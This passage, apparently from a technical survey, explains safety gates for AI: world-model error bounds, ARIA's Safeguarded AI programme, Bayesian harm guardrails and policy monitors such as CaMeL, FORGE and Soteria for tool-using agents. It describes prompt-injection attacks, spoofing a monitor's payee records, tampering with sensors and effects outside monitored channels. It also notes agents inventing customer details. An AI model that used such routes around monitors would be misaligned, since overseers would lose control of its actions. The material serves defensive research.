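After one second the robot is at 1.3 m, the edge of the predicted interval, and the monitor reports nothing. After two seconds it is at 2.6 m, outside the predicted range of 1.9 to 2.5 m, so the monitor applies the brakes. If they slow the robot by 1.2 m/s every second, as designed, it stops at about 3.3 m. But the slope that made the robot faster may also weaken its brakes. If they slow it at only half the designed rate, the robot needs 1.4 m to stop and hits the wall.

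The fallback therefore needs a proof that does not depend on the assumption that has just failed. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an automated car, monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions it was designed for, and the backup system has a more limited specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

Monitors detect some violations too late for a fallback and miss others entirely. Once a DNA synthesiser has shipped a sequence, it cannot recall it. A monitor that sees only the latent state of the cart and pole cannot tell that the cart is about to leave the track. When an assumption concerns a probability, a single observation rarely contradicts it, so the monitor may need hundreds of crossings to detect that a ledge has become more slippery. Monitors complete the guarantee for grids and vehicles that can reach a safe state quickly, but for irreversible actions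 the world model has to be right before the gate approves anything.

### A small error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and give a simple formula for taking this into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a policy is proved safe in the model, it is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

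With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the formula guarantees only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps. The true probability may be much higher, because many wrong predictions do no harm. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error. For the same 99% guarantee, a gate that checked one action every second for a year would need an error rate of about 3 in 10 billion.

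The formula also requires the error rate to stay below ε at every step, whatever has happened before, so a low average over many runs is not enough. If 1,000 runs each go wrong once, all at different steps, the average error rate at any step is at most 0.1%, but every run contains an error.

Ammann mentions that an AI could be verified for a short period and shut down unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier and gives engineers regular chances to correct the world model. Without corrections, errors accumulate over successive short periods just as they would over a single long period.

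A capable agent makes the problem worse because it proposes the action with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be wrong. Suppose the model is wrong about one possible action in 1,000, and the agent compares 500 actions at each step. The chance that the 500 include at least one mispredicted action is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. In the worst case, mispredicted actions always look best, for example because the model predicts a shortcut through a wall. The agent then proposes one at 39% of its steps, and the chance of ten steps without an error is below 1%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as when the latent filter's fallback chose the one action wrongly predicted to escape a crash.

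Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger for specifications. A measurable proxy for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once an AI optimises against it (Goodhart's law). They also advise assuming that powerful AI will create situations unlike any in the data. Both points apply to a world model's error rate, which engineers would usually measure on ordinary actions in familiar situations.

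A sound model avoids this weakness because it includes every real outcome of every action, so no amount of searching will lead an agent to an action that is safe in the model and dangerous in reality. This is the best argument for choosing over-approximation over a model that is accurate on average, and it makes the words "if feasible" in the definition a serious concession. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, has proposed another approach, a probabilistic guardrail that tries to bound the risk when nobody knows which model is right.

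### ARIA's programme

David Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper".

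The plan had three technical areas. Theorists and programmers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. Application teams would then test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA funded 22 theory projects in subjects such as probability, logic and category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Their ultimate goal, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, is a language in which people can "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". At least seven had closed by September 2026.

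#### The change of plan

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the money was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected no team. ARIA redirected the money to a broader set of tools that would also cover software and hardware. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

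ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. ARIA had intended the first round to prepare for a service that would give access to powerful AI only through a gatekeeper, as a safer alternative to a general chat interface. A gatekeeper protects little if anyone can use an equally capable model without one, so the plan made sense only if developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. ARIA concluded that events had ruled this out.

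Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives two reasons for the changes: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier American military research programme in which verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Proofs on that scale took much skilled labour, which AI could now reduce.

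The thesis keeps much of the original theory. It calls for models that can represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and lists runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later targets. Ammann writes that for scientific models of climate or epidemics, the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency. A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still leave out real behaviour.

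The new focus moves the programme towards systems whose rules people have written down, where sound analysis has worked best since Astrée. ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers as its reasons. It does not mention a failed attempt to over-approximate a physical system, so the change is weak evidence for Dickson's view.

#### What ARIA has funded since

ARIA opened a call for cybersecurity projects on 20 May 2026. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written from ARIA's side, put the budget at £20 million and asked whether AI could help prove critical industrial software secure fast enough to matter. Working in eight-week sprints, teams must build security-critical components that are ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. They must also state the threat models and assumptions behind each proof. Innovate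 UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the funding as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and adds that a separate team will attack the products using AI tools. These attacks complement the proofs because an attacker can break an assumption that a proof relies on.

By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

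The earlier application teams were closer to the original question. Nine received funding, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. ARIA let these projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few. It highlights one on its programme page, a logistics project called SAILS led by the start-up HASH. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for the approach. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

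ARIA's account of SAILS includes no proof that a model covers what a real supply chain can do, no figure for how many safe decisions a gate would refuse, and no results for energy networks or clinical trials. Ammann named grids and supply chains as good candidates for the approach, but the programme has not yet published a test of a sound world model in either.

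## Bayesian bounds on harm when the right model is unknown

Nobody has shown how to build a sound world model of a person or a cell. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start with many world models, any of which might be right. Their gate calculates how plausible each model is given the data, then uses a pessimistic but still plausible model to estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the true probability is no higher than this estimate.

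A theory here is a candidate model that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Before any data arrive, the gate gives each theory a prior, which is its probability of being true. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory assigned to the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all theories. Each result is that theory's posterior.

### One floor, two theories

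A delivery robot is planning to cross a shiny floor. Under one theory the shine is varnish, and the robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping. Under the other it is oil, and the chance is 20%. The posteriors are 0.7 for varnish and 0.3 for oil, and the gate's limit is 10%.

A gate that takes the weighted average of the theories' harm estimates gets 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0607, or about 6%, and allows the crossing. A cautious gate uses the higher estimate, 20%, and blocks it.

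The average is accurate over many such floors. If 30% of them are oily, robots that cross them all will slip about 6% of the time. But this floor is either varnished or oily, and if it is oily, the true risk is twice the limit. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The majority can outvote that member, but the committee's highest estimate is always at least as high as that member's.

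If a gate blocked an action whenever any conceivable theory predicted disaster, it would block every action, because some theory always predicts disaster. The gate has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

### Independent observations

The simpler result applies when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. The gate multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product. For the floor, the products are 0.0007 for varnish and 0.06 for oil, so the gate uses the oil theory's harm probability of 20%.

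This rule is safe once the true theory has the highest posterior. Write w* and h* for the posterior and harm probability of the true theory, and w and h for those of the theory the gate picks. Then

w* h ≥ w h ≥ w* h*.

The first inequality holds because w* is the highest posterior, and the second because the gate picked the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the gate's estimate is at least the true probability.

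With enough data, the true theory will have the highest posterior probability if it is among the candidates with a prior above zero and no two candidates are the same distribution. On average, each observation moves the odds towards the truth. A single slip multiplies the odds on oil by 200, while a crossing without a slip reduces them by only a fifth.

The theorem guarantees that the gate eventually stops underestimating the risk, but it doesn't bound how much data this takes. Suppose the floor is oily, but the posterior for oil is only 0.4% so far. The product is then 0.0008 for oil and almost 0.001 for varnish, so the gate picks varnish and allows a crossing with a 20% risk.

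### Observations that depend on past actions

An agent chooses its actions based on earlier results, so its data are not independent. The true theory may also never have the highest posterior probability. For example, a robot that always avoids shiny floors may never see anything that distinguishes varnish from oil.

For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall very far. Let w* be its current value. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation z a probability p(z), and the posterior-weighted average of all the theories gives it m(z). Bayes' rule changes 1/w* to

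(1/w*) × m(z)/p(z).

Since the true probability of z is p(z), the expected new value of 1/w* is its current value times the sum of m(z) over the possible observations. That sum is at most 1, so 1/w* never increases on average.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The paper compares the quantity to a share price that isn't expected to rise. If the price had a better than 1 in k chance of reaching k times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and waiting. The inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

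The gate can therefore rank the theories by posterior and, for a chosen cutoff c, keep each one whose posterior is at least c times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. If c is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. As long as it does, the gate's estimate is at least the true probability of harm. Because δ covers all the steps together, this gate, unlike the Gaussian-process shield, doesn't have to divide its permitted error among its checks.

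If varnish and oil each had a prior of 0.5 and δ is 5%, c must be below 0.025. With c at 0.02, the gate blocks the crossing until the posterior for oil drops below 2%. If that posterior starts at 0.3, it takes 14 crossings without a slip to drop that far. Like a robust shield, the gate blocks the trials that could prove it wrong, so someone else has to make those crossings.

Adding candidate theories makes the system more cautious. With 1,000 equally probable theories, c must be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of 1 in 20,000 can block an action. Because the designer doesn't know which theory is true, they have to set c for the least probable theory that the guarantee should cover.

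### Covering theories instead of states

Sound analysis takes the worst case over a set of states that must contain the real one. The Bayesian gate takes the worst case over a set of theories that must contain the true one, much as a robust shield does with its sets of transition probabilities. But adding states to an analyser's set can only make the analysis more cautious, whereas adding a theory can make the Bayesian gate less cautious.

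Suppose the designer adds a third theory, that the shine is wax, which is as harmless as varnish. Wax now has half of the posterior, leaving 0.35 for varnish and 0.15 for oil. A gate with c at 0.2 would have kept oil before, but now drops it and allows the crossing. The theorem remains true, but adding wax reduced the prior probability of the other theories, so the designer has to lower c to keep the same guarantee.

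Keeping a set of theories helps with questions that the data cannot settle. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so the data favour neither. With a small enough c, the gate probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the gate can then refuse the first attempt to tamper. Once the data reflected tampering, they would favour the second theory, which is wrong.

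### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown payouts. Each of ten arms has a visible list of ten random bits, and the experimenters draw a hidden list of ten bits. An arm's average payout is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each payout varies randomly around that average. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's expected average payout, so the arms that pay the most on average are also the most likely to cause an explosion. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior.

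An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the gate refuses every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each gate and several limits on the probability of an explosion.

| Harm estimate the gate uses | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability, which a real gate could not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions at low limits. At higher limits, frequent explosions and usually less reward than with the true probability |
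| Theory with the largest product | Few explosions and little reward |
| Highest in the plausible set, c near 0 | Almost every action refused, so few explosions and little reward |
| Highest in the plausible set, middling c | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Highest in the plausible set, c near 1 | Few refusals and frequent explosions |

Even the gate that used the true probability allowed many explosions at a limit of 10%, because the risks accumulate across actions, as they do under a probabilistic shield. With 25 actions at 10% each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

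The guarantee applies only when c is so low that the gate is nearly useless. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ at 5%, c has to be below 0.00005, and with c near zero the gate blocked almost every action. At the intermediate values that let the agent earn rewards, the guarantee does not apply, and the cautious gate did no better overall than averaging over the theories.

The test favoured averaging, however, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the gate used as its prior. This made the averages correct over many episodes. A designer in the real world does not have the true distribution to use as a prior.

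Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability when an agent chose actions at random. With a large c, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less.

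### When no candidate is right

None of these bounds holds if the true theory is not among the candidates. The paper gives the example of a fair coin when the only candidate theories are two equal and opposite biases, such as 70% and 30% heads. The posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

A posterior that does settle can be worse, because with independent data it concentrates on the candidates that best fit the observations, and these may be wrong about harm. If the shiny floor has a loose tile that slides only under a heavy load, every crossing with an empty robot will make the varnish theory more probable. The gate will then assign a low probability of harm to the first loaded crossing and approve it.

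*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that a correct model is among the candidates. It defends the assumption by letting a theory be any combination of ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, of any length, a definition that includes every known scientific model. The prior strongly favours short theories. If it halves with each additional bit, a theory that takes 100 bits to write has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. For the 2024 bound to cover this theory at a δ of 5%, c would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³². If a gate keeps theories this improbable, then for almost any action at least one of them will predict disaster. Broadening the set of candidates therefore makes the cautious gate refuse more safe actions.

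In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed excessive refusals as an open problem. They suggested that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, but they gave no bound on how many safe actions the gate would refuse. They also hoped to derive bounds on harm from partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong with a plan, which might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything.

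The posterior is also hard to compute. A computer can easily handle the bandit's 1,024 theories, but a gate for the real world would need a neural network to estimate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. To allow for the network's errors, the 2026 paper proposes leaving a margin and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. For instance, if the estimate is always within 2 percentage points of the exact value, a gate that refuses every action with an estimate above 8% enforces a limit of 10%. But the paper leaves measuring the error to future work, and the 2024 paper left open how to stop an agent from exploiting actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

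A forum post with the same title as the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?* acknowledges that getting the harm estimates would probably also require eliciting latent knowledge, the unsolved problem of getting a model's outputs to reflect what it has learned. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

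*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail for AI agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio explains that the system would estimate whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and, if so, reject it. Bengio is the scientific director of LawZero, the non-profit developing the system.

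The 2026 paper is LawZero's safety case for the predictor at the centre of this design. Its guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system gives an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if giving it raises the probability too much. Both predictions approximate averages over the posterior, like the 6% for the shiny floor, rather than using the cautious choice among theories. A strict threshold could still block that crossing, but the 2024 guarantee about the true theory doesn't carry over. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety result is relative to the posterior, and that whether the data suffice to recognise a hazard is a separate question.

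Their theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. They define a predictor as dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set level. At any step of training, the probability of having such a predictor is at most

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The authors argue that both are small because serious harm would require many coordinated misjudgements, and training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

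The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a real network's errors may be far from independent. If one mistaken belief about psychology, held with a probability of 1%, caused all 10,000 misjudgements, the chance of all of them occurring would be 1%. The authors acknowledge that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare. They exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, as well as adversarial queries. A guardrail for untrusted agents would have to deal with both.

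The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents a formal argument that rests on assumptions, with experiments still to come. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed an experiment on whether language models notice disturbances to their internal activity, but no test of the harm bounds.

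LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Testers could evaluate the guardrail by counting the harmful actions it approves and the safe ones it refuses, without knowing whether the true theory is among the candidates.

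## Policy enforcement for language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools. The model writes a call such as "send email", with a recipient and a text, and an ordinary program carries it out. A gate can check each call before the program runs it. As in a simplex design, the gate is designed to handle any call the AI might propose, so it doesn't have to predict what the model will do.

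The main danger is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in an email, file or web page as an instruction from its user. Nobody can list all the ways a model might react to such text, so a gate can over-approximate simpler things: which data may have influenced a call, which tools a task may use, and in what order the agent may call them.

### Labels for untrusted data

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a museum's opening hours and email a summary to her sister. The user's request is trusted and the museum's web page is not. If "untrusted" ranks above "trusted", anything computed from several inputs gets the highest label among them:

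label(y) = max(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ)).

The model computes the summary from the request and the page, so the summary is untrusted. The gate refuses to email the summary under a rule that no email may contain untrusted text. The summary is harmless, so the refusal is a false alarm.

The label marks every value that the page could have influenced, including many that it didn't. Each step passes the label on to its output, so an influenced value keeps the label no matter how often the model rewrites or translates the text. The tracking is therefore sound for data flow, as long as the system records every input to every step.

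A looser rule might allow untrusted text in an email if the recipient's address is trusted. The user supplied her sister's address, but the model wrote the call after reading the page, which could have made it substitute another address. A model's output may depend on everything it has read, so the gate has to label the whole call untrusted, including the address. Once the model has read one untrusted page, the gate has to label every later call the model writes the same way.

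### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) avoids this problem by fixing the address before any model sees the page. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the museum task, the program could be:

```
page = read_page("city museum")
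hours = ask_quarantined_model("Find the opening hours", page)
send_email(sister_address, hours)
```

An interpreter runs the program. To extract information from untrusted text, it calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tags and allows or denies the call. In this program the address is trusted and only the opening hours are untrusted, so a policy can allow the email.

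An instruction hidden in the page cannot add a tool call, because the program was complete before the interpreter opened the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that the quarantined model must not control which steps run. If the program deletes a file whenever a message sounds urgent, the sender can cause the deletion.

The fixed program alone doesn't protect the data. Hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong opening hours. If the program had to find the recipient's address in a message, hidden text could supply a different one, and only a policy on the tags would stop the email. The guarantee therefore depends on those policies, the interpreter and the decision about which tools return trusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formally verified interpreter for such agents, reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and finds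 that some kinds of task require softer ones.

Planning in advance also has drawbacks. The privileged model has to write the code that processes each tool's output before seeing any of that output. In tests reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), agents achieved reasonable success only after the researchers added the full output format to every tool description. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that plans fixed in advance can be too restrictive when an agent has to discover a legitimate target while it works, such as when a user asks it to pay whichever bills have arrived.

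Nikolaou and colleagues analyse CaMeL's programs before they run. They turn the programs into finite-state machines and check them against rules about order, for example that the agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team has approved. They treat each loop as a free choice between making another pass and exiting. This covers any number of passes, but they acknowledge that it may block some safe programs. If a program fails the check, the privileged model receives the path that broke the rule and tries to repair the program.

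### FORGE: rules over a graph of influences

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which lets the agent plan as it goes. FORGE uses a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge connects each event to any later event it may have influenced, so a model's reply has an edge from every message in its context. Some of those messages may not have influenced the reply, but the extra edges can only cause false alarms, whereas a missing edge can hide a danger.

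The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language whose programs always finish with a definite answer. One policy in the paper works like this:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret.
- FORGE denies any action that sends data outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

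Before each action, FORGE works out everything that follows from the graph and the rules. This policy would allow the museum email. If the agent had also read the user's bank statement, FORGE would block the email, even if the summary contained nothing from the statement.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the rules deny it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are faithful. Users therefore have to trust the monitor, the rules, and the code that intercepts actions and records events.

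Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which tool results may contain planted instructions. In every configuration below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Gate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
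| List of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

For the second gate, a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools that the agent may use. This lowers task success by about ten percentage points, and it can't stop an attack that needs only those tools.

The information-flow policy comes from an earlier system, FIDES. It forbids any consequential call once the agent has untrusted text in its context, and the agent then completes 60% fewer tasks. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. With this policy, the agent completes nearly twice as many tasks as with the information-flow policy, but untrusted text can influence an authorised action in ways the stricter policy would prevent.

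The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding those, the attack success rates are 0.3% for the information-flow policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written reply, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

On τ²-Bench, in which agents serve airline and retail customers under detailed company rules, FORGE raised average task success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then correct itself. The gain was largest, at 31 percentage points, on the airline tasks where FORGE had blocked at least one action.

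### Soteria: tool contracts, a verified plan and a monitor

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a plan in advance and also monitors each call. It starts from tool contracts, which state the conditions a tool's inputs and outputs must satisfy. A payment tool's contract, for instance, may require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output. Further rules constrain the sequence of calls. One airline rule allows a cancellation only after a check on the same reservation confirms that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights.

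The agent first writes its plan as a graph of steps, with conditions on the branches. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks every path through the plan, assuming that each tool may return any result that fits its contract. The contracts serve as the world model, and they are sound if they allow every result the tools can actually return.

In one example, the plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the past 24 hours. Dafny finds that the plan can cancel the reservation without checking whether any flights have already been flown, so Soteria rejects the plan and prompts the model to repair it. The main tests allow eight retries. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

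The model carrying out a plan may depart from it, even if the plan is fully verified, so a monitor checks each proposed call against the contracts and rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative. If a tool's result breaks the tool's contract, Soteria stops the task, because the proof relied on a false assumption.

The plan matters most for rules about what must happen later. A monitor can stop an agent from writing to a file it hasn't read, but cannot make the agent read the file back afterwards. Dafny can require this later read on every path that completes the task. Such proofs are usually hard with an over-approximation, but Soteria makes them easier by accepting only plans without loops.

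He and his colleagues ran 207 tasks with each of four models, and Soteria broke none of the written rules. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without breaking a rule. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks, and the researchers used 43 that involve files, documents and the command line.

| Benchmark | No gate | Best other method | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
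| τ²-Bench, retail | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The absence of violations was almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. This result shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules express the company's policy.

The gains in success depend partly on a weak baseline. Without a gate, Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of the retail tasks, even counting runs that broke the rules. It often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. Palumbo et al. measured 88.4% for the older Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark without a gate. He et al. set the models to low reasoning effort, which may explain part of the difference. They also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. In those runs, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a simpler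 rule monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

On the airline tasks, the monitor contributed more than the proof. With Gemini 3 Flash, verifying the plan left the success rate at 32%. A library of reusable sub-plans raised it to 38%, and the monitor raised it to 62%. Soteria costs more when it has to replan at each turn of a conversation. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a gate.

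### Rules that a language model writes

A company's policy is usually written in ordinary language, and someone has to translate it into formulas. In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and rules, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. The process took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. When He and colleagues later audited the results, they still found wrong and missing rules. FORGE can also use a language model to translate a policy, and Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation carries no formal guarantee. A proof based on such a translation applies to the original policy only if the translation is correct.

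The translation can be well formed but have the wrong meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of translations into a formal planning language. Up to 96.1% of the translations were well formed, but GPT-4o captured the intended meaning in only 24.8% of cases, and the best fine-tuned model in 34.2%. Current models may do much better, but when a translation omits a condition, the verifier will report that an unsafe plan has no violations.

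ActGov also uses a language model while the gate is running, to fill in some of the records that describe each proposed call. The set of records is fixed and includes, for example, whether the tool is allowed and whether a parameter came from an untrusted source. A language model also proposes the rules over these records and revises them until the solver Z3 proves that no possible combination of records can violate the chosen safety requirements. Administrators then review the rules before anyone uses them.

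A language model computes part of the abstraction map α from the first section, and nobody has proved that its records cover the real situation. If the model records that an address came from the user when it came from an email, the gate may allow the call, because Z3's proof, though correct, is about the recorded situation and not the real one.

### When blocking costs tasks and when it saves them

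In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor. Their five general rules require approval before risky actions such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, because ordinary tasks such as paying bills involve sending money.

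Much of this imprecision comes from the data. Each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user cannot approve actions and the rules flag every risky one. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that flags a payment only if the payee is missing from earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%, so this refinement, unlike Astrée's, missed some real dangers.

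The narrower rule also requires trustworthy records. If an attacker can plant text that the monitor reads as account data, the monitor can treat a stranger as a known payee. This attack worked in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then counted a payee as known only if the name came from a lookup that the agent itself had made. This stopped the attack without changing detection or false alarms.

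A gate can also block dangerous actions but leave the agent unable to finish its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with two small open models. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Checking multiplied the text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8, an overhead the paper calls the verifier tax.

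Dantas and colleagues use the same name for the gap between blocked actions and safe completion. They summarise the claim as enforcement reducing the rate of safe success, but Sah and colleagues' figures don't show a reduction. The rate was already between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, and was between 0% and 4.7% with the version that included the company's rules. It didn't fall for either model in either domain. Dantas and colleagues also suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes, such as inventing customer details, but agents invented such details without a verifier too.

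This verifier was also far from a sound gate, because it was a language model and the system let the action through after three rejections in a row. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study in a narrow setting.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that simple checks can raise task success. Some of the airline tools in τ²-Bench will carry out a forbidden change without reporting an error. In 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem. They added four checks that read the database before a change, for example to see whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when they repeated the test with new random seeds and three times as many trials.

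Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. The checks added little in the retail domain, where the tools already reject forbidden changes. If a check crashes, the system allows the call, which avoids some false alarms but makes the system unsound.

Blocking can thus save a task if the forbidden action would have spoiled the result and the agent can find a permitted alternative. It reduces task completion most when the rules forbid something the task needs, as the information-flow policy did on AgentDojo.

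### Effects beyond the tool boundary

These gates can be sound about the events they record at the interface between the agent and its tools. FORGE doesn't cover code that opens a network connection outside the channels it monitors. Engineers can add more channels, but they first have to know that the connection exists, and in the next section's security tests they didn't always know.

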